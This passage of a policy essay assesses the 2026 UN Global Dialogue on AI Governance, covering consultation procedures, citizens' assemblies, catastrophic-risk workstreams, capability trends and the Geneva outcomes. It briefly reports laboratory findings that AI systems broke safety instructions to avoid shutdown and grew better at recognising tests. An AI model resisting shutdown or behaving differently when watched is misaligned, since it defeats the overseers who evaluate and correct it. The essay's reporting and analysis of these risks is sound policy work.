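1. **Save a baseline.** Before reading any submissions, the drafters save an outline of their text. It covers jobs that AI may replace but not data workers.
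2. **Separate the points.** Staff divide the submission into individual claims and requests, give each a number and note whom the alliance consulted.
3. **Ask for evidence.** The alliance sends contracts, pay records and interviews. Companies that buy data work get a chance to reply.
4. **Decide.** The drafters accept, change or reject the point and write down their reason.
5. **Send back the draft.** The alliance can correct a misunderstanding before publication.
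6. **Compare.** An outside reviewer compares the final text with the saved outline.

The reviewer could then judge the result:

| Final text | Influence |
|---|---|
| "Stakeholders raised labour issues" | Hardly any |
| Data work appears as an example under employment | Added content to an existing category |
| Harm to workers who help build AI gets its own category | Changed the categories |
| Governments should inspect data-work companies | Changed the conclusions |
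| Data work does not appear, but the drafters publish a reason | Considered and rejected |

Dozens of groups may make the same point, so the reviewer often couldn't credit any one of them. The reviewer could instead assess all the submissions on data work together. Drafters could also add a phrase just to pass the test, so a new recommendation should count for more than a mention.

A more serious weakness of the essay's version is that drafters can pass only by changing the text, so they would fail even when they rightly reject a claim because the evidence for it is poor. Publishing a reason for the rejection should therefore also count as a pass. The Global South Alliance similarly recommended reports that explain how the organisers considered each contribution.

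The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does this. It answers review comments in writing and publishes both the comments and the answers. For its 2021 report on climate science, it answered more than 78,000 comments. The Dialogue received only a fraction as many submissions, but it also has far fewer staff and much less time.

### The Citizens' Track

Written submissions favour people who belong to organisations and know how to write for the UN. The proposed Citizens' Track would hold community assemblies on AI around the world and connect them to the Dialogue. Connected by Data, a British group that works on public participation, helped launch it at the Geneva Graduate Institute on 7 July (Connected by Data, 2026). It follows a similar track on climate policy that began at the COP30 conference, according to the group's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026).

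The organisers are considering short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. Formal assemblies usually choose members by lottery to reflect the population. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and agree on recommendations. The organisers hope to support hundreds of community assemblies, which could adapt to local customs and languages.

Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks the leaders of AI institutions to create "docking points", where they would consider the assemblies' conclusions. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for a public role in reviewing commitments. Davies's proposal would be stronger if docking points included a duty to reply, because without one an assembly's recommendations could go unread.

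Assemblies chosen by lottery are a good way to find out what the public thinks is acceptable, but they are less suited to gathering evidence about particular harms. If one person in a thousand does data work, a random group of 100 people will include no data workers about nine times out of ten, so it is better to ask data workers themselves what the work is like.

### Who speaks for a community?

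People within a community disagree. Some data workers, for example, may want stricter rules while others fear losing their jobs. An NGO may also present the views of its leaders or funders as those of everyone it claims to speak for. Elections and lotteries can make representatives more legitimate, and an NGO can at least disclose whom it asked, how it chose them and who paid. The final text can also record disagreement.

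But a person does not have to represent anyone to report a fault. If one Hausa speaker shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, others can repeat the test. Representation matters much more when people have to choose between priorities, such as privacy and cheaper services.

Governments have a stronger claim to represent their countries than NGOs do, and they can change the law, but they may also be responsible for the harm. A diplomat from the fictional Marenia would be unlikely to bring up the undisclosed face recognition tool its police use in New York. Bąk and colleagues ask for more influence for both "Global Majority governments" and affected communities, but do not explain what should happen when the two disagree. Letting people submit evidence without any government's permission would help, though those who do may need protection from their own governments.

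Nationality is also a poor guide to who has power over AI. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in New Delhi that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". Robodebt harmed people in a rich country, while ministers and business owners in poorer countries may profit from systems that harm their neighbours.

### When testimony and measurement disagree

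People can correctly report a harm but mistake its cause. For example, a man who is refused a loan may blame an algorithm when a bank employee made the decision. Testimony also cannot show how common a problem is, so Marenia's legal aid group needed the welfare ministry's records.

Measurements have faults too, as the garbled answers in AfriGuard and the mistranslated test requests show. Testimony is most useful for deciding what to measure and for noticing when a measurement makes no sense. If testimony and a measurement conflict, investigators should check both before assuming the measurement is right.

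The amount of evidence required should depend on the decision. A few credible reports may justify pausing a hospital chatbot for a week, because a mistaken pause would do little harm. A permanent ban needs more evidence. At the 8 July meeting, some participants wanted policymakers to act on harms that human rights groups had already documented, without waiting for scientific consensus. Acting without consensus is reasonable for well-documented abuse, but less so for broad claims, such as those about AI's effect on public trust.

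### Would it slow decisions?

Consultation takes time, and AI changes quickly. Participants at the same meeting called speed the critical challenge for any permanent body that governs AI. Translation, travel and replies to submissions would also cost money, and the Dialogue has very little. Davies argues that participation can help break political deadlock, but it can also give opponents of a rule more chances to delay it.

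Early participation can save time. The native speakers who found the "warm a car" mistake could have corrected it before anyone ran the test. Local data can also improve models quickly. After training on AfriGuard examples, one small model's score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 per cent.

The Dialogue makes no emergency decisions, so it can take a few months to gather evidence for a yearly text. A regulator facing a dangerous product cannot wait for a citizens' assembly, so it should act first and then ask the people affected whether the problem has stopped and whether the remedy has caused a new one.

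## Should the UN have a standing process for catastrophic risk?

The essay's last demand is for a permanent workstream on catastrophic and existential risk. Bąk and colleagues want it to have regionally balanced members, independent technical assessments, and a formal role for governments and researchers from the Global Majority in shaping risk frameworks. These frameworks set out which dangers matter, how to test for them, and which results should lead to action. The companies that build frontier models currently set their own danger thresholds, with no outside verification.

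The three authors hope the Dialogue can help define which AI capabilities need "collective oversight, restraint and coordination".

### Why should people exposed to a risk have a say?

Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI amounted to an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. If a powerful model helps criminals shut down hospital networks, patients may die in countries that neither built nor bought the model. The company and its home government get much of the benefit from releasing the model but bear only part of the harm, so they may accept a risk that is too high for everyone else.

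Suppose, for example, that a new model would bring $50 billion to its home country and $20 billion to the rest of the world. It also has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, a quarter of it at home. The expected damage is $100 billion.

| | Home country | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $50 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion |
| Expected damage | $25 billion | $75 billion | $100 billion |
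| Balance | +$25 billion | −$55 billion | −$30 billion |

A government that considers only its own country would allow the release, although the world would be worse off. Nobody knows the real probability, and money is a poor measure of extinction because no later gain could make up for it. But the incentive to take risks with other people's safety does not depend on the exact numbers.

This argument supports giving exposed countries a say but does not settle how much. If each of 193 governments had a veto, companies could release almost nothing. A right to see and respond to the evidence would be much weaker, but governments are more likely to agree to it.

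Restraint can also harm people who had no say in it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) recount in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide in June 2026. Customers in other countries lost access because of officials who did not answer to them. The government reversed the decision after 18 days.

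### Can AI systems do ever longer tasks?

Bąk and colleagues support their demand by pointing out, correctly, that AI systems are completing longer and more complex tasks that used to require human experts.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates how long a set of software tasks would take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, this length was 2 hours and 42 minutes. The Scientific Panel cites research in which the length doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, it would reach 9 to 22 hours a year later.

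The estimates are less certain for long tasks. The range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable enough to run a hospital's computers unsupervised.

Other tests show fast progress too. The Panel's preliminary report shows the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rising from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines about 40 tests into an index. The best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The Panel's figures end in May 2026 and are already out of date.

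The Panel also cites a test of AI research engineering in which agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since.

### From long tasks to catastrophe

The risk from an agent that can do longer tasks depends on what else it can do and whether people can stop it. An agent that can do a week of accounting, for example, is mostly useful.

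The Panel's clearest evidence of dangerous abilities is in cybersecurity. In a test where agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. A frontier model also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software. The makers of the Firefox browser used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, but with help from advanced models they fixed 423 in April 2026.

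The Panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at telling when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. No known method guarantees that an AI agent will follow instructions. These are serious warnings, but a laboratory test does not show that a system in ordinary use would escape human control.

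The evidence on biological weapons is less complete. The Panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood.

The United Nations report only partly supports the essay. The Panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not estimate how likely such outcomes are or discuss human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, told reporters that progress could stop soon, continue, or speed up as AI takes over more AI research. He thought governments should make decisions that would work in any of these cases.

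### What does the Scientific Panel leave undone?

The Panel summarises research and does not test models. On 1 July 2026 a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said "the prescribing" would happen the following week in Geneva.

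The Panel leaves policy to the Dialogue for good reasons. Bengio thinks that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and he pointed to the political wrangling over summaries of climate research. But the Dialogue cannot prescribe policy either, and it has no procedure for making it. This gap is the best argument for a workstream, which could at least turn the Panel's findings into options for governments.

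Another general report from the UN would add little, because much of the scientific work on catastrophic risk already happens elsewhere. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that began at Bletchley. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. Before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended keeping a report on advanced AI separate from a broader UN assessment. It feared that the report would lose speed, focus and independence if one organisation ran both.

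A workstream could instead address questions these reports leave open, such as who should be told first when a frontier model finds a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The developers of the most capable cyber models limited early access to organisations they chose. That kept the models away from most criminals, but it also let companies decide who could defend themselves first. A hospital in Marenia, the invented country from earlier, may run the same software as one in California without being on any developer's list for early access.

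Governments could start by asking the Panel for a brief on catastrophic risk, which would not require a new body. The Panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states, and it plans briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but catastrophic risk is not on its published list. Neither the Panel nor a workstream could cover military AI, because the General Assembly excluded it. This rules out germ warfare by a state, but they could still cover a germ attack by a private group.

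### Is the Panel independent enough?

A workstream that relied on the Panel would also inherit doubts about the Panel's independence. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel has not shown how it prevents capture, though they do not claim that anyone has captured it. The UN names the Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not publish amounts or conditions in the report. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no public declarations from individual members. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

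Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns against relying on companies' safety tests but uses evidence from developers and people close to them. Their criticism extends to the doubling time for AI tasks. METR does not build frontier models, but it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. The result may still be right, but readers cannot check what the company asked METR to leave out.

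Another complaint, that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why, is less convincing. Five of the report's eight headline findings are about matters such as unequal access, disinformation and human rights. Ressa said that the members could include only what they all agreed on, so contested claims needed the most evidence. But a report limited to what everyone accepts can hide disagreements among members, and Tucker and colleagues are right to ask the Panel to publish minority views.

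The article discloses its authors' and publisher's interests. Virginia Dignum, one of the authors, was on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Independence from governments is a separate problem. During negotiations over the Panel's design, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and more say in nominations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Countries in the Global North strongly opposed this. A separate workstream could give developing countries part of what they wanted without letting any government edit the scientific findings.

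### Does catastrophic risk distract from everyday harm?

Some people who wrote to the UN before Geneva wanted it to focus on dangers other than catastrophic risk. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics in Germany, asks in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She sees AI as something people design and usually sell, and she wants companies to be liable for their products and governments to invest in regulators.

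Most of this is compatible with a workstream. A criminal can use a model to attack a power grid even if the model has no aims of its own, and the model's developer can still be responsible for weak safeguards. But liability is a poor deterrent for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

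Bryson's warning about centralised governance is harder to answer. If one global body made the decisions, companies would need to win over only that body. This is a strong argument against giving a UN workstream the power to license models, but a much weaker one against a workstream that publishes evidence and leaves the decisions to governments.

Talk of losing control can also make it seem that nobody is to blame. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, although he approves of the Panel's finding that design and deployment decisions cause most of the harm. A workstream could reduce this problem by naming the decision behind each danger, such as a company's choice to release a model that had failed a safety test.

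The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative made a different objection in their joint submission. They want the Dialogue to look beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological security and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. But they also ask for working groups between the yearly sessions and a clear list of risks that builds on the Panel's work. They agree with Bąk and colleagues on much of the structure, and cybersecurity would belong in either version of the process.

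The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group based in Thailand, wants the Panel to make Big Tech's ownership and business model its central finding. On this view, a workstream that tests models one at a time would not explain why companies build them so fast.

The essay's aims are also in tension, because Bąk and colleagues want a short list of workstreams, and giving one to catastrophic risk leaves fewer for exploited workers or abused women. A government with two AI specialists may be unable to follow both subjects. Catastrophic risk could also attract most of the money, because rich countries are exposed to it themselves.

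The essay's case for lived experience also fits this subject less well. Data workers can describe their working conditions, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe on the scale the authors fear. People in poorer countries do know how disasters unfold where they live. A hospital manager can explain how long the generators last and whether staff could go back to paper records. The Panel finds the Global South especially exposed because it relies on foreign software and has limited ability to recover. A risk framework based only on a model's abilities would leave out this exposure.

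Some practical work would help with both current harms and catastrophic risk. A model whose safeguards fail in Kiswahili endangers Kiswahili speakers and gives attackers elsewhere a way around its English safeguards. An incident-reporting system could record both the harm a chatbot does and early signs of a larger danger.

### Can only the countries with the laboratories act?

Sceptics can point out that most countries have no authority over the companies that build frontier models. In 2026, American companies and the US government were making many of the important decisions about those models.

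On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Brookings notes that the order is voluntary, rules out any licensing requirement and uses a classified process to decide which models it covers. A US government centre also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but it was unclear how these would work alongside the order.

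The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the access scheme. The national standards institute, which runs the testing centre, has only an advisory role. Brookings adds that the only purpose the order gives for the 30 days is deciding whether a model is covered. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

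A UN workstream could not overrule any of this, but other countries can still act. The Panel notes that single companies dominate several steps in making advanced chips, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Governments can also set conditions for selling AI in their markets, although a small country has little bargaining power on its own. Whatever Washington decides, every country has to prepare its own hospitals, banks and power stations for attacks.

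Interest in restraint also extends beyond the countries with leading laboratories. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that experts met in Geneva to discuss a possible Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. A study launched at the meeting compared the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It found common ground on measuring frontier models and evaluating them before release, so a workstream could begin with those subjects.

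It could also influence technical standards. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE argues that the most consequential decisions are spread across choices about technical design and standards, rather than made primarily in treaties. If she is right, helping to write a widely used safety test may matter more than giving a speech in Geneva.

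### Could a UN body get the access it needs?

Outside evaluators need a company's agreement to examine a closed model in depth, and the terms can limit what the public learns. One example is OpenAI's right to approve METR's findings. The Panel notes that independent experts assess medicines and aircraft, but finds that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings generally agreed that the world needs more independent evaluators, in addition to government AI safety institutes.

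Some tests of AI models require deep access. For example, researchers can train a program to predict whether a model is being honest from its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The Panel notes that outsiders can check a closed model this way only if the company gives trusted evaluators deeper access. A UN group that could only type in questions would have to judge a possibly deceptive model by its answers alone.

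How much access a UN assessment needs depends on what it is testing:

| What the UN wants to test | Whose cooperation it needs | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A model with downloadable weights | Nobody's | What the model can do after users remove its safeguards |
| A closed model already on sale | The company's, since it can block an account | How the model responds to ordinary users and attackers |
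| An unreleased model, or the inner workings of a closed one | The company's, and perhaps its government's | Dangers before release, and signs of hidden behaviour |

The UN could do the work in the first row now, if it had the money. For the work in the other rows, it would do better to hire evaluators who already have access than to build its own laboratory. The workstream would choose the question, and the evaluators would run the test and publish the answer. The AI company could remove trade secrets from the answer, but not unwelcome findings. If a company refused the test, the workstream could publish the refusal.

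Regional balance makes access harder. An American company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to a group that includes officials from China or Russia, and sending detailed attack methods to 193 governments would be reckless. A balanced group could still choose the questions and see the conclusions while the evaluators kept the technical details. That would give Global Majority members less than Bąk and colleagues want, because those members would have to trust experts whose work they could not fully check. Having teams in two regions repeat the tests on downloadable models would help build that trust.

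The money would also have to come from someone other than the companies. The Panel's secretariat depends on donations and only has to support the writing of reports, while testing needs engineers, computers and secure premises. Several governments could share the cost through a common fund, so that no single donor could choose the questions.

The workstream could start with a modest assessment, such as testing whether a downloadable model helps amateurs break into the kind of hospital software Marenia uses. Evaluators could recruit 40 volunteers and give them a copy of the software on isolated machines. Half would use the model and half would use only a search engine. If nine people succeeded with the model and three succeeded without it, the success rates would be 45 and 15 per cent.

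That 30-point difference would be worrying but imprecise. With so few volunteers, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 57 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 22 to 38 points. The workstream would have to decide whether to pay for a larger test or recommend precautions immediately. In either case, the software's makers should get the details of any flaw first, and hospitals should have time to install the fix before the results are published.

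## What did Geneva produce, measured against the essay?

On the first day of the Geneva session, a reporter asked whether anything concrete would come of it. López named two results: the Co-Chairs' Summary and the Partnerships Hub, the UN website for voluntary initiatives. She said people had told the co-chairs that they wanted "more than simple speeches", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. There is no evidence that Bąk and colleagues' essay influenced the outcome, but the essay provides a useful standard for judging it.

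### The programme

The meeting had 12 official sessions. Monday morning began with speeches by Guterres and other UN leaders, followed by an hour on the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, two hours of statements by governments, and one hour for companies, researchers and civil society. In the afternoon, participants chose between a session on AI's opportunities and one on AI divides.

The sessions on safety and human rights ran at the same time on Tuesday morning. Each lasted three hours, an hour longer than in the co-chairs' draft plan, according to the programme on eTrade for all, a UN-led website on digital trade. The afternoon had a panel on existing AI governance initiatives, more government statements, the "Dialogue of Dialogues" and a closing ceremony.

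The plenary sessions for governments' statements lasted three and a half hours in total. If every delegation had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds.

### How many people came?

The UN counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), with over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

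The larger number probably includes people who registered but did not come. In his closing speech, Tammsaar mentioned more than 4,200 "registered participants" from nearly 170 UN member states, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the last afternoon. The UN may also have corrected its count. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, cites the UN's FAQ for the 4,200 figure, but the FAQ now gives the lower number.

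Even the lower count shows wide participation. The UN has only 75 members besides the 118 countries that had been party to none of the seven earlier AI initiatives, so if all 163 countries were UN members, at least 88 of those 118 attended. The United States also took part, although it had voted against the Panel's members and criticised the Dialogue. Its speaker, Katy Strickland, said that companies often understand AI's development better than governments do, and wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

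### Who was missing or could not speak?

Some of the people whose input the essay emphasised most were absent. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chair of the human rights session, told the final plenary that the session had heard from no AI workers. One such worker and a participant from the Commonwealth could not come because they were refused visas.

Bonyo also said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had spent only €200. She gave no source for these figures, but a meeting in Switzerland does cost more to attend for people who live far away and need a visa. The UN had only four contributors to its travel support.

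The entry rules were another obstacle, because participants from outside government needed accreditation and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. A delivery driver with evidence about an app's pay algorithm would have needed an organisation to send him, as well as the fare and possibly a visa.

Attendees were not guaranteed a chance to speak. They had to sign up in advance to speak from the floor, and the organisers set the microphones to cut off automatically. Tammsaar asked everyone to email their statements whether or not they got to speak. López said at the end that she hoped there would be more time in future to hear all the speakers. The closing ceremony overran, and staff had to clear the room for another event.

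The head of UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, said local governments are largely missing from global discussions about governing AI, even though they already use it in decisions that affect people's daily lives.

### From principles to practice

Much of what people said in Geneva would have pleased Bąk and colleagues. Tammsaar concluded that the world had enough principles and ambition but faced "a gap of practical mechanisms". He wanted governments to arrive in New York in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". Participants also called for a shift from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

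Several governments made specific proposals. Chile proposed a multilateral network of sandboxes with common rules, where developers can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Thailand offered itself as a place to try out global principles and share the lessons. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems.

But the speakers wanted to put different things into practice. Austria's state secretary called for a binding global framework, saying, "Good intentions do not stop harm. Rules do." Indonesia's minister took almost the opposite position, which she summed up as "capacity before compliance". Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, thought countries could keep different rules if they agreed on definitions, technical standards and ways to report incidents.

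These disagreements matter because almost anyone can support "implementation" while it remains a general aim. Governments could call for it every year, as they have with principles. Choosing a first project would mean postponing the approach preferred by Austria, Indonesia or Costa Rica.

The head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership of governments, foundations and companies, told the plenary that the partnership would launch an open-source chatbot two days later. The model came from Switzerland, the computing power from Finland, the data from India and the safeguards from an American non-profit. The project shows that international technical work can go ahead without a UN decision, though a chatbot needs far less political agreement than an inspection system.

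### What is in the Co-Chairs' Summary?

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page Summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Co-Chairs' Summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. **Opportunities and risks.** AI could do a lot for development and innovation, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
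2. **Divides.** Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
3. **Human rights.** People must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and in particular the protection of children.
4. **Cooperation.** No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

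These four points resemble the text that Bąk and colleagues complained about. They contain no task, deadline or responsible person, and few governments would object to any of them. The first two do share one important view with the essay, that skills and institutions are necessary as well as technology. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also highlights this emphasis on the ability to shape and govern AI, particularly in developing countries.

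Even this limited agreement may be weaker than it looks, because the four areas are the co-chairs' own observations. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. Japan and Türkiye also did not mention human rights in their statements, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law. The omissions suggest that human rights were not a priority for every government, though a government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it.

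The fourth area, follow-up, includes support for using the UN as a meeting place but does not recommend a particular structure. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs noted views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments therefore still disagree about the "architecture" in the essay's title.

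Catastrophic risk is not among the four areas. The first mentions risks in general, and the only specific danger in the list is harm to children. Civil society groups wanted the Summary to include red lines, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They asked for bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative AI design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas contain no such bans, which is unsurprising because the text was supposed to reflect views nearly everyone shared.

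Evidence from outside government was meant to feed into the Summary. López told reporters that the Summary would draw on the written submissions as well as the discussions. According to the United Nations transcript, the organisers of the session on opportunities also wanted the session to produce "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider. The fourth area endorses involving companies, researchers and civil society, but that does not show whether their evidence changed anyone's conclusions.

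### The Child Safety Pledge and the Partnerships Hub

Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva. When an AFP reporter asked whether it was ready for endorsement, none of the three officials at the press conference answered directly. Tammsaar, who was also president of UNICEF's executive board, said governments could put aside their political differences on child protection. He may be right, and a pledge on one clear subject could become a good first workstream. But the UN's account of the results lists no signatories and describes no way to check whether companies or governments keep the pledge.

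The Partnerships Hub took submissions from May until 23 June, so its contents were ready before the Dialogue began. The UN's count of more than 350 entries includes announcements and initiatives as well as commitments. López described the Hub as a place for initiatives "that are already happening". The Hub can help a ministry in one country find a useful project in another, but the count does not measure how much new work Geneva produced. Contributors had to meet eligibility criteria, but these are not a check on results.

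### A reporting task for UN agencies

A less prominent launch on the second afternoon came closer to the essay's idea of architecture. ITU and UNESCO jointly lead an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, to which more than 60 UN bodies belong. In the outcome document of WSIS+20, a UN review of digital policy, governments gave the group the task of mapping the UN's AI capacity-building programmes, including fellowships, looking for gaps and reporting back to the Dialogue.

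The group presented its first findings in Geneva, along with an improved UN AI Resource Hub, a website where officials can search for training and other help. The group had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 involved more than one UN body. UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel said the work produced mostly AI tools and research, while training and reporting on results remained limited.

These findings are useful because they identify a fixable problem. If the share of joint projects is still one in seven in 2027, governments can ask ITU and UNESCO why. The task also has named leaders and an audience, which most proposals in Geneva lacked. But it covers only what UN agencies do, and it came from a UN process separate from the Dialogue.

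### What was the "Dialogue of Dialogues"?

According to the UN, the "Dialogue of Dialogues" was a 90-minute plenary near the end of the second day. The co-chairs of the four thematic sessions had two minutes each to report on their discussions, and other participants then spoke from the floor. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, gave a keynote at the plenary, according to APC (2026).

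Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) uses the same name for something much larger, a proposal from the meeting to link AI governance initiatives around the world. On this account, smaller groups of countries would work on shared problems and connect their results through the UN. Some groups could pool computing power, for example, and others could agree on standards for detecting deepfakes. The UN's digital technology office would take the approach forward.

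The UN's description is more accurate, because the plenary was on the programme before participants arrived, and the UN's list of results contains no new system for linking initiatives. Chatham House's version does fit the UN's aim of connecting existing efforts, which López repeated in closing. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, also told reporters that countries need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree. She noted that alliances across regions had acted first on climate and human rights.

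Chatham House also discusses the most specific suggestion, Costa Rica's idea of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. It could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A regulator in a small country could then use another country's safety test without having to work out what its categories meant. Such standards would do little to restrain the United States or China, but other countries could start without them.

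### How did Geneva measure up?

The essay contains four main demands, but its first demand has several parts that need separate judgements.

| What the essay wanted | Result | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Workstreams | Discussed | The United Nations transcript records calls for work to continue, but the UN lists no workstreams among the results |
| Regional stewards | Absent | The UN had co-chairs for each topic in Geneva but lists nobody to lead the topics afterwards |
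| Reporting cycle | Partly met | In the United Nations transcript, ITU describes a duty on UN agencies to report, with no equivalent for governments |
| Evidence route | Partly met | The UN invited and published submissions, with no duty to reply to them |
| Capacity-building as the foundation | Partly met | The Co-Chairs' Summary calls it essential, and a network of AI centres has begun work |
| Global Majority expertise as governance knowledge | Partly met | The United Nations transcript shows Global Majority ministers leading sessions, but also the absence of AI workers |
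| Standing process on catastrophic risk | Absent | The UN lists none among the results |

Bąk and colleagues wanted Geneva to end with a short list of workstreams. It ended with four broad areas of agreement, which did not meet the essay's first demand by the deadline the essay set. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on safety with Bogantes, asked for "continuity between the dialogues" and said that work had to continue after that day, but she did not have the power to assign it to anyone.

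A workstream did begin in Geneva the next day, but outside the Dialogue. According to Global Network Initiative, the UN human rights office and BSR, a sustainable business network, launched it at the 8 July meeting of 180 people at the Palais des Nations. Its subject is how to build human rights checks into the design of AI products.

The case for partial credit on Global Majority knowledge rests on who led the discussions. Three of the four government co-chairs came from Global Majority countries (Gabon, Senegal and Costa Rica), and the fourth came from Spain. None came from Asia or the Pacific, where most of the world's people live. The United Nations call for candidates required non-governmental co-chairs to apply as a "senior representative or equivalent". That helped to find experienced chairs such as Bonyo, but hardly anyone could have qualified through experience of harm alone.

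Outsiders can already run a simple version of the essay's test by comparing the submissions with the Summary, since both are public. However, the co-chairs did not have to explain what they left out.

Capacity-building did best. Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, co-chaired the session on AI divides and counted 43 speakers there. He reported gaps in funding, skills, participation, languages and trust, as well as the familiar infrastructure gap. The scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! think universal access to AI and the ability to govern it is the theme most likely to lead to commitments. Baerbock expected the proposed global fund to exist by the next Dialogue but could not give an amount.

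Speakers in Geneva gave catastrophic risk more attention than its absence from the four areas suggests. According to the United Nations transcript of the safety session, Finlay recalled that Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them. Romania's representative wanted restraint where the stakes were highest and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers. But the scholars found very little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. A standing process under the Dialogue could fill only part of that gap, because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

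### Preparing for New York

López had told reporters that work between the two sessions would depend on the next co-chairs. Her mandate and Tammsaar's ended with the Summary, and Williams and Cha were not appointed until 16 October, so the Dialogue had no co-chairs or stewards for more than five weeks.

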